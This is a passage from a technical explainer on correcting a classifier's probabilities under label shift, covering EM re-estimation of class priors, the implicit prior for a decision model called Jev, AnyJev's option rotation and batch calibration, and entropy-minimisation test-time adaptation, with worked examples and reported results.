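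Suppose the bank's classifier returns only two scores, 0.50 and 0.056. On ordinary days 10% of messages get the higher score. After the outage the bank receives 3,000 messages, of which 1,200 are complaints, and 700 get the higher score. The average score is 16%, far below the true 40%, because every score is still based on the old prior. Correcting the scores with 16% as the new prior and averaging again gives 22%, and further rounds bring the estimate to 40%.

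EM converges to the frequencies under which the new texts are most probable. Saerens and colleagues warned that it might stop at a local maximum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar later proved that the function EM maximises is concave, so it has no such points (*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, 2019).

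The method needs a batch of messages, because a single message gives almost no information about class frequencies. Once the bank has an estimate, it can apply that estimate to individual messages as they arrive.

### Too few messages

Suppose the bank runs EM on the first four messages after the outage, which the classifier scored 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. The old frequency of complaints is 10%. The table compares the estimated share of complaints in these four messages with the estimate for the batch of 3,000.

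| Round | 3,000 messages | Four messages |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 41% |
| 2 | 22% | 68% |
| 3 | 26% | 82% |
| 4 | 30% | 89% |
| After convergence | 40% | 100% |

With four messages, EM estimates the share of complaints at 100%. The correction then gives all four a probability of 100%, including the one scored 0.05. Starting from a different value doesn't help, because the likelihood has only one maximum.

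This happens because a score counts as evidence of a complaint whenever it is above the old frequency. A score of 0.2 looks low, but it is twice the usual 10%. Only the message scored 0.05 is evidence against a complaint, and it is weak evidence. The four texts are $9 \times 5 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 45$ times as probable if all messages are complaints as they are under the old frequencies. EM returns the single best-fitting complaint frequency, regardless of how many others fit almost as well.

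Saerens and colleagues propose testing whether the class frequencies have changed, and advise correcting only if the result is significant. The test compares twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio with a chi-squared distribution. Here the result is 7.6, and for two classes anything above 6.6 is significant at the 1% level. The estimate of 100% therefore passes the test, but the chi-squared comparison is valid only for large batches.

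One remedy is to make extreme estimates harder to reach. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), Sulc and Matas added a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over possible class frequencies. This works like adding imaginary messages to the average. With ten imaginary messages at the old frequency (one complaint and nine others), the four real messages would move the estimate only to 23%. The operator has to choose how many to add, and too many would hide a real change.

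The batch size needed depends on how well the classifier separates the classes. In tests by Saerens and colleagues on artificial two-class data, one class had a true share of 20%, and the average estimate of that share was between 20% and 27% for every batch size from 1,000 down to 100. Those are averages over ten runs, so the estimate from a single small batch could have been further off.

### When the correction improves accuracy

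Saerens and colleagues also measured accuracy on three medical datasets, with small neural networks trained on equal numbers of each class and tested on a 20/80 mixture. EM raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. Using the true frequencies instead of EM's estimates would have given 78.3%, 79.1% and 92.6%. Always answering with the more common class would have scored 80% on all three datasets, better than the corrected networks on diabetes and liver disorders. On the artificial data, correcting when the frequencies had not changed lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9%.

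The most thorough test on text gave less favourable results. In *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020) used Reuters news stories and four older kinds of classifier, such as logistic regression. Each run had 1,000 training stories and 1,000 test stories with randomly chosen class frequencies. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers.

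For calibrated classifiers, EM reduced the Brier score by about 28% with two classes and 6% with five, but made it 28% worse with 10 classes and 72% worse with 37. For uncalibrated classifiers, it made the score worse on average even with two classes. The benefit increased with the size of the shift. Esuli and colleagues recommend EM only when the classifier is calibrated, there are about five classes or fewer, and the shift is large.

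The failure with many classes may partly be another effect of small batches. With 37 classes, 1,000 test stories average 27 per class, and EM has to estimate 36 independent frequencies from them.

### The implicit prior

The correction divides by each class's old frequency. For a fine-tuned classifier, this is usually the class's share of the training data. Jev and other models that classify from a description have no training data for the task, so there is no old frequency to look up.

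Iqbal and colleagues use the implicit prior instead, which is the model's average predicted distribution on unlabelled examples from before the shift. For $n$ examples and $L$ classes it is

$$\hat\pi(y) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y \mid x_i) + \epsilon}{1 + L\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.001$$

The small $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero for a class the model never predicts. The examples must come from before the change. If the bank first switched the model on during the outage and averaged its predictions on those same messages, EM would already be converged at the start and change nothing.

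If the model were perfectly calibrated, its average prediction would equal the true class shares, but a model with the right average can still be miscalibrated. For example, it might overstate complaints in long messages and understate them in short ones, so that the errors cancel out. EM relies on each probability being right under the old frequencies, which a correct average does not guarantee. Iqbal and colleagues therefore treat the implicit prior as a proxy whose usefulness has to be tested.

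The implicit prior can also be far from the true class frequencies. In the financial sentiment data, 59.5% of the sentences are neutral, but Jev's implicit prior for "neutral" is 41.0%. In the hate speech data, 30.9% of the posts are hate speech, but the implicit priors of Jev and two open decision models for that class are between 44% and 58%.

Starting EM from the true class shares, when the operator knows them, made calibration worse. On financial sentiment, Jev's calibration error under shift was 10.7 points without correction, 8.9 with EM and the implicit prior, and 17.2 with EM and the true prior. Jev predicts "neutral" about 41% of the time even on ordinary data. If EM starts from the old frequency of 59.5%, it attributes the gap to a fall in neutral sentences and lowers the probability of "neutral" further. The implicit prior already reflects this tendency, so EM responds only to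 changes from it.

Alexandari and colleagues proved a version of this for trained classifiers. When nothing has shifted and there is plenty of data, EM stays at the starting frequencies only if they equal the model's average prediction. They therefore recommend using the average prediction on held-out data as the old prior, even when the true class frequencies are known.

### Jev and DeBERTa under simulated shift

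Iqbal and colleagues tested Jev and two open typed decision models, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B, against classifiers trained on each task. The main trained classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, a BERT-style encoder fine-tuned on 3,090 to 15,330 examples. The five datasets cover financial sentiment (3 classes), hate speech (3 classes), question types (6 classes), and digital assistant requests (HWU64, with 64 classes, and CLINC150, with 150).

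To simulate shift, they drew random class frequencies centred on those of the training data, then resampled the labelled test set to match. They chose 35 statistical tests before the final runs and corrected the significance levels for the number of tests. Twenty compared the open decision models with the general language models behind them. The other fifteen, three for each dataset, tested whether Jev's calibration error grew more than DeBERTa's under shift, whether Jev's errors above a confidence threshold grew more than DeBERTa's, and whether EM reduced Jev's calibration error.

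On 50 shifts chosen in advance, Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than DeBERTa's only on financial sentiment, by 1.7 points. That result is weak because Iqbal and colleagues had already used that dataset's test set in trial runs, as they disclose, and because it depends on which shifts they drew. Averaged over 2,000 shifts, the difference on financial sentiment fell to 0.4 points, and the largest difference on any dataset was 1.0 point, on question types. The difference on financial sentiment had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across single shifts, so 50 shifts are too few to measure such a small average difference.

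Stronger shifts hurt Jev more than DeBERTa on all five datasets. On hate speech, for instance, calibration error rose by 2.5 points for Jev and 0.7 for DeBERTa. But it rose by 3.3 points for a simple trained classifier based on word counts, so Jev's lack of task-specific training doesn't explain the difference.

### How much EM helped

EM with the implicit prior lowered Jev's calibration error under shift by 2.7 points on financial sentiment (95% interval 1.6 to 3.7) and by 1.8 points on hate speech (0.8 to 2.7). It had no significant effect on the other three datasets. The two gains are more reliable than the differences between Jev and DeBERTa, because EM also lowered the error on both datasets in five other sets of 50 shifts. They are also larger than the variation between repeated runs of Jev, which often returns slightly different probabilities for the same input.

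The table shows calibration error in points, averaged over 200 separate random shifts, so the reductions differ slightly from those in the tests. "Labelled" means that Iqbal and colleagues first recalibrated the model on labelled examples from before the shift, then applied EM.

| Dataset | Jev, uncorrected | Jev, EM | Jev, labelled | DeBERTa, uncorrected | DeBERTa, EM | DeBERTa, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
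| CLINC150 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| HWU64 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Financial sentiment | 10.7 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Hate speech | 27.1 | 25.4 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 11.6 | 3.7 |
| Question types | 5.9 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

EM removes about a sixth of Jev's calibration error on financial sentiment and a sixteenth on hate speech, while recalibration with labelled examples removes about two thirds and three quarters, respectively. Most of the error comes from Jev's overconfidence, which is present even without the shift. On unshifted hate speech data, Jev gives at least 90% confidence to 45.5% of the posts and classifies 67.4% of those correctly. Even when Iqbal and colleagues replaced EM's estimate with the true new class frequencies, the error on hate speech was 18.3 points.

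EM did little harm in this study, even with 150 classes, where the results of Esuli and colleagues would suggest a large loss. The task was easier because, for each assistant request, every system saw only the 18 to 22 options in the group that contained the correct answer. Jev's Macro-F1 on CLINC150 was 97.8 points in this setup, which left little uncertainty for EM to redistribute.

The correction is also limited because Jev's interface rounds probabilities to two decimals. EM adjusts each probability by multiplying it, so a zero stays zero. Suppose a class rises from 1% to 20% of messages. A message with a probability of 0.004 for that class should move to about 0.09, but if the interface returns 0.00, the corrected value is still 0. Jev gave the correct answer a probability of exactly zero on between 0.4% and 7% of the test examples, most often on hate speech.

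### Accuracy after the correction

All of these gains are in calibration. Iqbal and colleagues report neither accuracy nor Macro-F1 after EM, so the study gives no evidence that the correction made Jev choose the right class more often. Changing the probabilities can change which class comes first, so accuracy could have risen or fallen, and better average calibration is compatible with either.

Before any shift, DeBERTa had a higher Macro-F1 than Jev on every dataset. The gap was 0.2 points on CLINC150, 3.1 on HWU64, 4.9 on question types, 11.8 on financial sentiment and 18.9 on hate speech. Jev's score of 51.4 on hate speech would be a poor basis for a filter even if the model were well calibrated. The best evidence here for a gain in accuracy is still the medical results of Saerens and colleagues, which come from networks trained on balanced classes, where the mismatch was large and known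 in advance.

### Confidence thresholds

The bank needs to know whether its confidence threshold still works after the outage. Iqbal and colleagues set a threshold for each system on data from before the shift so that the system accepted 80% of its own answers, then measured the error rate among the accepted answers.

On average, the thresholds still worked well after the shift. Jev's error rate among accepted answers rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial sentiment and from 3.1% to 3.9% on question types. DeBERTa's changed by at most 0.3 percentage points on any dataset. The choice of model affected the error rate much more than the shift did, since DeBERTa's error rate on financial sentiment was 7.9% at the same coverage.

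A bank experiences one particular shift, which may raise the error rate far more than the average shift does. On financial sentiment, one shift in twenty raised Jev's error rate among accepted answers by 9.6 points or more, and the worst raised it by 12.4. The corresponding figures for DeBERTa were 3.4 and 5.9. On hate speech, the worst shift raised Jev's error rate by 22 points. These increases cancel out in the average because other shifts favour classes that the model handles well.

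The same logic applies when a threshold controls how many messages go to people. Iqbal and colleagues advise rechecking thresholds on the new traffic. This takes far fewer labels than retraining, because a reviewer needs to mark only a sample of the accepted answers.

### Corrections that use labelled data

The labelled recalibration in the table is bias-corrected temperature scaling, which Alexandari and colleagues introduced for use before EM. Ordinary temperature scaling divides the model's class scores $z$ by one number, $T$, which makes all predictions more or less confident. The bias-corrected version also adds a constant $b$ for each class:

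$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y/T + b_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}/T + b_{y'}}}$$

An operator fits $T$ and the constants on labelled examples from before the shift, averages the recalibrated predictions to get the old prior, and then runs EM on the new, unlabelled inputs. The constants matter because a model can be overconfident and also favour particular classes, as Jev does with hate speech, and a single temperature can't remove that preference. In 31 of the 35 cases Iqbal and colleagues tested, calibration error rose more under shift for temperature-scaled models than for uncorrected ones.

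The labelled sets had 775 examples for financial sentiment and 1,921 for hate speech. With that many labels, a small trained classifier already beats Jev on both tasks. Labelled recalibration therefore makes most sense for an organisation that has to keep its current model, or that can reuse labels it collected to evaluate that model.

Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton and colleagues published in 2018, works from the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a labelled sample from before the outage shows that the bank's classifier catches 80% of complaints and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. After the outage it flags 35% of messages. The new share of complaints $q$ must satisfy

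$$0.80\,q + 0.05\,(1 - q) = 0.35$$

so $q$ is 40%. With more classes, the two error rates become a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, and the equation becomes a system of equations. The method needs only predicted labels, so it works with poorly calibrated models and with services that return no probabilities. It does need enough labelled examples of every class to fill in the table, and it can produce negative frequencies, which users set to zero.

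Lipton and colleagues used the estimate to retrain the classifier with reweighted examples. An operator who can't retrain can use it in the Bayes correction instead, but that requires probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues compared the approaches on images and found that EM after bias-corrected calibration generally did best. Iqbal and colleagues did not test black-box shift estimation because they were studying what an operator can do without labels.

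In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025) relax the requirement for good calibration in another way. Their method first counts the classes among the most confident predictions, then works through the rest in order of confidence, updating the frequencies after each one. It beat EM on two image datasets, but they did not test it on text. It also assumes that the most confident predictions are nearly always right, which is not true of Jev on hate speech.

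### What resampling leaves out

Iqbal and colleagues created their shifts by drawing the same test texts in different class proportions. The texts within each class therefore stayed the same, as the Bayes correction requires. They call this an optimistic case for the method.

A real outage would change what customers write as well as how many complain. They would write about failed logins instead of late fees, perhaps more angrily, and some who only wanted to know when the service would return would sound like they were complaining. EM can't distinguish these changes from a change in class frequency. If the classifier gives angry questions a higher complaint score, EM raises the estimated share of complaints, and the correction then raises the complaint score of every message, including those the classifier had right.

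The gaming forum runs the same risk if its filter mistakes slang for abuse. The significance test doesn't help, since it only checks whether different frequencies fit the scores better. An operator can catch large errors by labelling a small random sample of new messages and comparing its share of complaints with EM's estimate. If the true share is 40%, a sample of 100 messages will usually show between 30% and 50%.

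The experiment also assumed that the correct answer was always among the options. For the assistant requests, Iqbal and colleagues replaced the known group with one chosen by a simple classifier, which picked the wrong group for 6 to 7% of requests. Accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points for every system. On the misrouted requests, the language models and decision models were on average 70 to 84% confident in answers that could not be right, while DeBERTa was 42 to 51% confident. Correcting the class frequencies can't fix these errors, because the correct class has a probability of zero.

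## Removing label and position bias from a frozen model's answers: AnyJev

A bank that runs an open language model on its own hardware can get typed decisions from it without a hosted service like Jev. AnyJev, open-source software that a team mostly at Nokia published in 2026, gets these decisions from instruction-tuned models without changing their weights. The probabilities it reads depend partly on irrelevant details of the prompt, such as the order of the options. These errors are present from the first day, unlike the change in the messages that EM corrects for. AnyJev has two corrections for them, neither of which needs labels for the messages it classifies.

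### Reading a class from the next token

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it knows. AnyJev builds a prompt from the message, the question and the options, with a letter in front of each option, and ends it with an instruction to answer with the letter only. It runs the model once over this prompt, looks up the next-token probability $p(\ell_j)$ of each letter $\ell_j$, and rescales the results to add up to one:

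$$\tilde p_j = \frac{p(\ell_j)}{m}, \qquad m = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p(\ell_j)$$

Suppose the model gives 0.54 to "A" (complaint), 0.30 to "B" (question) and 0.12 to "C" (praise). Then $m$ is 0.96, and the three classes get 56%, 31% and 13%.

The sum $m$ shows whether the model was about to answer. When a formatting mistake ended the prompt too early for gpt-oss-20b, $m$ was 0.000. The letters still had tiny probabilities that produced plausible answers after rescaling, so someone checking only the answers could have missed the mistake.

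Reading the answer this way introduces two biases. Whatever the message says, the model gives some labels more probability than others, such as "Yes" over "No" and early letters over late ones. It also favours some positions in the list. The two biases are hard to tell apart in an ordinary prompt because "A" always comes first. The *AnyJev Technical Report* measures their combined effect by reversing a list of 20 options. Averaged over eleven models, this changed the answer for 32.8% of customer messages to a bank and 33.4% of newsgroup posts.

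A deployed classifier usually keeps its list in one order, so users never see an answer flip. But the flip rate implies that about a third of its answers depend on that arbitrary order.

### Why rotation cancels position bias

To counter position bias, AnyJev classifies each message once for every rotation of the option list. With options 1, 2 and 3, the rotations are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, so every option appears in every position once. AnyJev then averages each option's log probabilities across the rotations.

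Suppose an option's score is the sum of a part $f_i$ that depends on how well option $i$ fits the message and a part $h_j$ that depends only on its position $j$. If option $i$ is in position $j$ in rotation $t$, its log-probability is

$$\log P_t(i) = f_i + h_j - N_t$$

The term $N_t$ makes the probabilities in that rotation add up to one. Over all $K$ rotations, option $i$ passes through every position once, so its average log-probability is

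$$f_i + \bar h - \bar N$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean of $h_j$ over all positions and $\bar N$ is the mean of $N_t$ over all rotations. Both are the same for every option, so rescaling removes them and leaves only $f_i$. Averaging the probabilities themselves would not cancel the bias exactly, because $N_t$ varies between rotations.

In the invented example below, the right probabilities are 40% for complaint, 50% for question and 10% for praise, and the model doubles the weight of whichever option comes first.

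| Order of the options | Complaint | Question | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, question, praise | 57.1% | 35.7% | 7.1% |
| Question, praise, complaint | 26.7% | 66.7% | 6.7% |
| Praise, complaint, question | 36.4% | 45.5% | 18.2% |
| Average of the logarithms, rescaled | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

A single reading in the first order would have returned the wrong class.

### Results with many options and with few

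The table shows averages over eleven models for the two 20-option tasks and over eight models for prompt injection, a yes-or-no task of spotting texts meant to override a model's instructions. Each model classified 300 texts per task. The batch correction is AnyJev's second correction, and the temperature is the recalibration described earlier, which AnyJev fits on 100 to 500 labelled examples.

| | Bank messages (20 options) | Newsgroups (20 options) | Prompt injection (2 options) |
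|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one reading | 66.5% | 60.9% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy, all rotations | 73.7% | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, rotations and batch correction | 75.2% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Answers that flip on reversal, one reading | 32.8% | 33.4% | 18.0% |
| Answers that flip on reversal, all rotations | 13.8% | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Calibration error, one reading | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.2% |
| Calibration error, rotations and batch correction | 22.3% | 28.5% | 17.0% |
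| Calibration error, with temperature as well | 8.8% | 9.9% | 9.5% |

Rotation raised accuracy for all eleven models on both 20-option tasks, but one very weak model, SmolLM2-1.7B, inflates the average gains. It changed its answer on 87% of bank messages and 92% of newsgroup posts when the option list was reversed, and rotation raised its accuracy by 26 and 35 points. Without this model, the mean gain falls from 7.2 to 5.4 points on bank messages and from 5.9 to 3.0 on newsgroup posts.

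Rotation mainly protects against an unlucky order. On four combinations of model and task, the averaged answer was 3.5 to 9.3 points more accurate than the worst single rotation, but 0.3 to 2.3 points less accurate than the best one. An operator with enough labelled data to find the best order could match the averaged answer's accuracy with one pass per message.

Rotation improves accuracy little when there are few options. Eight models made 1,704 decisions on the public part of JevBench, a benchmark for typed decisions whose questions have 3.6 options on average. Rotation changed accuracy by +0.6 points (95% interval −0.4 to +1.8). For a filter that only separates toxic from benign comments, rotation should therefore make the answers steadier, but perhaps not more accurate.

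Neither correction makes the model's confidence trustworthy. On newsgroup posts, the two together slightly increased the calibration error, and only fitting a temperature, which requires labels, reduced it much.

### Order dependence that survives rotation

After rotation, 13.8% and 18.3% of answers on the 20-option tasks still flipped, though none would have if position bias were exactly additive. Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, explains that rotation changes an option's position but keeps the circular order of the list. Whatever follows "lost card" in one rotation follows it in all of them, except where the list breaks at the end. $K$ options have $(K-1)!$ circular orders, about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for 20 options, and AnyJev averages over only one of them. Two options have only one circular order, which is why the flips disappear completely on prompt injection.

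Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, found direct evidence against the assumption that the bias is additive. They left Qwen3-8B's three highest-rated options in place and shuffled the other 17. This changed 15.3% of the answers, compared with 17.8% when they shuffled all 20 options. An additive bias can't produce this effect, because moving a lower-rated option would not change the scores of the top three.

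Later tests of AnyJev's rotation on five datasets agree with the original results. Shuffling the options changed 18.6% of the answers of two open models with a single reading and 9.3% with rotation. Hosted models have the same problem to a smaller degree. Shuffling changed 5.3% of Jev's answers and 13.2% of GPT-6 Luna's, and rotation reduced this to 2.2% and 6.6%. Rotation also raised accuracy by 0.9 points for Jev and 1.8 points for GPT-6 Luna.

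Sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them removes the flips, because every input order then produces the same prompts. This only makes the answer consistent, as it already was for a classifier with one fixed list. A different sorting rule could still give a different answer. Zhang's own method reorders the options by their current scores, rotates them again, and averages the results over 20 rounds. It improved calibration in nearly every test, with accuracy similar to AnyJev's, but with 20 options it takes 400 passes per message.

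Huang and colleagues propose a faster method called Runoff. It asks the model about each option separately ("is this the correct answer?"), keeps the three or more options with the highest scores, and rotates only those. With 20 options it was three to four times as fast as full rotation and nearly as accurate (73.8% against 74.5%). It did worse on exam questions that require reasoning, where the first step more often discarded the right answer.

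### Spending fewer passes on clear messages

Full rotation takes one pass per option, so an 18-option question takes 18 passes. Every pass starts with the same message, so a server that stores the computation for it avoids repeating most of the work. AnyJev saves more by stopping early when the answer is clear.

AnyJev reads widely spaced rotations first, starting with the original order and then the one shifted by half the list, because neighbouring rotations are nearly identical prompts. After each reading it updates the average and computes the margin, the difference between the two highest log-probabilities. It stops once it has taken at least two readings and the margin has reached a threshold $\tau$.

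The operator chooses the threshold $\tau$ by running all the rotations on a sample of unlabelled messages and checking how often the early answer differs from the full one. They pick $\tau$ on a third of the sample and verify it on the rest. If the two answers differ on $d$ of $n$ verification messages, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate. One disagreement in 600 messages gives a limit of 0.79%, which meets AnyJev's target of 1%. If no threshold passes, AnyJev runs every rotation.

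With Qwen2.5-7B, the verified rule needed an average of 10.6 of 18 passes for sorting requests to a digital assistant and 9.0 of 20 for newsgroup posts. With Qwen3-8B, the rule failed verification on both tasks. The threshold for the assistant requests was 10.25, so the leading option had to be about 28,000 times as probable as the runner-up. These models are so overconfident that a ratio of 100 to 1 isn't enough to decide the answer.

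An earlier run picked and checked the threshold on the same 600 messages. It needed only 7.3 passes and made 2.2 times as many decisions per second as full rotation, but on new messages it disagreed with the full procedure 1.3% of the time, above the target. The threshold therefore has to be checked on different messages from the ones used to pick it.

The limit applies only to agreement with the full procedure, because unlabelled messages can't show whether the full procedure is correct. In the faster run, the early answers matched the full ones 98.7% of the time, but both were correct on only about 70% of messages. If the model misreads a message with great confidence, the procedure stops early and the answer stays wrong. The limit also assumes that new messages resemble the sample, so a service outage that changes what customers write would invalidate it. The operator can repeat the agreement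 check on the new messages without labelling any, whereas an accuracy check would require labels.

### Dividing by the average prediction

AnyJev's second correction deals with a model that favours some answers whatever the input. It comes from Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*. The operator averages the model's predictions over the unlabelled inputs seen so far and divides each new prediction by that average:

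$$p_{\text{corrected}}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{\tilde p(y \mid x)}{\hat q(y)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\hat q(y)$ is the average predicted probability of class $y$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to remove. Zhou and colleagues use the full correction, $\alpha = 1$. AnyJev uses 0.75, which its developers chose by comparing settings on labelled data. The average updates as inputs arrive. After $n$ batches, a new batch with average $\bar p_{n+1}$ changes it to

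$$\hat q_{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat q_n + \frac{1}{n+1}\,\bar p_{n+1}$$

The correction needs no extra passes, and about ten unlabelled inputs gave most of the benefit in Zhou and colleagues' tests. On 13 language tasks, with one labelled example per class in the prompt, it raised the mean accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 66.2% to 74.4%, and the larger PaLM 2-L's from 75.2% to 81.1%. It lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy on three of the tasks, by 1.6 to 3.0 points. *RBCorr* (2026) also reports that the benefit depends on the task. Batch calibration gave the largest accuracy gains of three corrections on four-option datasets, but the paper's own method generally did better with two or three options.

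An older method, content-free calibration, estimates the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and divides the label probabilities for real inputs by the ones it gets for that input. But the content-free input can itself favor one label. In QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, filling both slots with "N/A" gives the model two identical texts, which it treats as a match. Content-free calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%, while batch calibration raised it to 82.5%.

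Content-free calibration did no better in the study of Jev and other decision models described in the previous section. On financial sentiment and hate speech, Iqbal and colleagues found that it lowered the Macro-F1 of every zero-shot model by 7.6 to 27.0 points. The analysis was exploratory and not among the tests they had fixed in advance, but the losses are too large to come from a few examples. Jev's calibration error under shift on financial sentiment rose from 10.7 to 47.2 points. The method is especially unsuitable for Jev because Jev rounds its probabilities, and dividing by values at or near zero produced weights that differed by up to a factor of a million. On the other three datasets, Macro-F1 changed by at most 2.7 points, except that one open model lost 9.8.

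### When the classes really are unequal

Like EM, batch calibration divides by the implicit prior, but it doesn't then multiply by an estimate of the new class frequencies. At $\alpha = 1$, this amounts to assuming that all classes are equally common.

Suppose 90% of the messages on a forum are harmless and a filter's probabilities are exactly right, so its average prediction is also 90% harmless. A new message scores 80% harmless and 20% harmful. The full correction gives it weights of $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.89$ and $0.2/0.1 = 2$, so the message becomes 69% harmful. With AnyJev's setting of 0.75, the weights are

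$$\frac{0.8}{0.9^{0.75}} \approx 0.87, \qquad \frac{0.2}{0.1^{0.75}} \approx 1.12$$

and the message is 57% harmful. The filter now flags everything that originally scored above 16% harmful. Among messages that score 20%, four out of five are harmless, so most of these changes turn a right answer into a wrong one.

You can't tell from the average alone whether the correction is a mistake. The average could also be 90% if half the messages were harmful and the model strongly favoured "harmless", and then dividing by the average would be right.

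Batch calibration can also counteract a correction for label shift, because it can lower the predicted chance that a given message is a complaint as complaints become more common. In the bank example, a message with a 50% chance of being a complaint on an ordinary day should have an 86% chance during the outage. With a setting of 0.75, batch calibration gives the message 84% on ordinary days, when the average prediction is 10%, but 78% during the outage, when the average is 16%.

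The largest test in the *AnyJev Technical Report* shows this drawback on real data. It contains 46,320 decisions, of which 17,572 are yes-or-no questions, 18,808 are choices among 2 to 10 options, and the rest are ratings on a scale. The table shows accuracy on all decisions and on the yes-or-no questions alone.

| Correction | Qwen3.5-9B, all | Yes or no | Qwen3-32B, all | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
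| None | 67.85% | 81.20% | 67.03% | 75.45% |
| Rotations | 68.01% | 81.37% | 67.59% | 75.96% |
| Rotations and batch, $\alpha = 0.75$ | 65.01% | 74.60% | 65.55% | 72.99% |
| Rotations and batch, $\alpha = 1$ | 62.21% | 70.69% | 62.80% | 70.10% |
| Rotations and content-free, $\alpha = 1$ | 58.95% | 60.68% | 59.24% | 58.20% |

Always picking the more common answer to each yes-or-no question would score 73.57%, so the answers are far from evenly split. These questions account for about 2.6 of the 3.0 points that the smaller model loses with batch calibration at 0.75. The earlier gains came from bank messages and newsgroup posts, where the classes are about equally common, as the correction assumes.

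Calibration can improve while accuracy falls. Batch calibration at 0.75 reduced the smaller model's calibration error from 4.9 to 4.2 points, so an operator who monitored only calibration error would have thought the correction helped.

Rotation makes no assumption about class frequencies, but it can still remove a useful preference. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026) tested both corrections on models that classify images. With a fixed list of ten kinds of land, a preference for early positions is also a preference for the classes listed there, and rotation lowered one model's accuracy from 57.3% to 54.5%. In a smaller test, rotation lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with the fixed order but raised it by 2.0 points when the classes were assigned to positions at random.

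Before dividing by a model's average prediction, Zhang recommends using 50 to 100 labelled examples to check whether the model's average probability for each class correlates with how often that class is correct. If the two are unrelated, the average probably reflects bias. If the correlation is above about 0.5, the average contains real information, and Zhang advises against dividing by it. On a set of image questions, the correlation was 0.83 to 0.86, and dividing by the average lost 2 to 15 correct answers, depending on the model. Zhang describes the cut-offs as rules of thumb, and a correlation means little with only two classes.

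A two-class filter can use the same labels to estimate the class frequencies and then apply the Bayes correction, with the average prediction as the old prior. If 90% of the forum's labeled messages are harmless, matching the average prediction, the message that scored 80% harmless keeps its score. If half are harmful, its probability of being harmful rises to 69%.

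## Updating a few weights on unlabelled inputs: entropy minimisation

An operator who has the classifier's weights can also use test-time adaptation in the strict sense, which means continuing to train the model on the texts it receives. These texts have no labels, so the model learns from its own predictions, usually by lowering their entropy.

### Tent in image recognition

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, developed the standard version for image classifiers. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal $x$ in two steps:

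$$\bar x = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma\,\bar x + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. An ordinary network stores $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the training images and reuses them after deployment. Tent instead computes them from each batch of test images. It then takes one small gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the average entropy of the batch's predictions. All other weights, more than 99% of the total, stay fixed. The step comes after the prediction, so it first affects the next batch.

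On small photographs from ten classes, damaged with noise, blur and similar effects, Tent cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ without changing any weights cut it to 17.3%, so the entropy step contributed about a tenth of the improvement. With 100 classes, the error rate was 67.2% without adaptation, 42.6% with recomputed $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and 37.3% with Tent.

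Tent had mixed results on other kinds of shift. It did not help on two sets of newly collected photographs, where the shift was natural and its cause unknown. Such shifts are closer to what a text classifier faces than artificial damage is. For a model trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, Tent lowered the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. When the training and test data were swapped, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

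Language models are transformers, which use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. The two steps are the same, but layer normalisation computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the signals for a single token, so there are no stored training values to replace. Tent therefore loses the step that produced most of its improvement on damaged photographs, and can only change $\gamma$ and $\beta$. BERT's base version has about 38,000 of these numbers among its 110 million weights.

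### One step, and six posts

Suppose a toxicity filter gives a post a 60% chance of being benign. Its score is $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.405$, and the entropy changes with the score at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -\,p(1-p)\,z$$

which is −0.097 here. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts this from the score, giving 0.503, and the probability rises to 62%. The calculation uses only the filter's own probability, so the result is the same whether the post is benign or toxic. A step of size 1 on the usual labelled training loss would raise the probability to 69% if the post is benign and lower it to 45% if it is toxic.

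An entropy step on a single score never changes the answer for that post, because it always moves the probability away from 50%. Answers change because posts share weights. Suppose the only adjustable weight is a shift that the filter adds to every score, and the filter takes one step of size 1 after each post. The posts below are invented.

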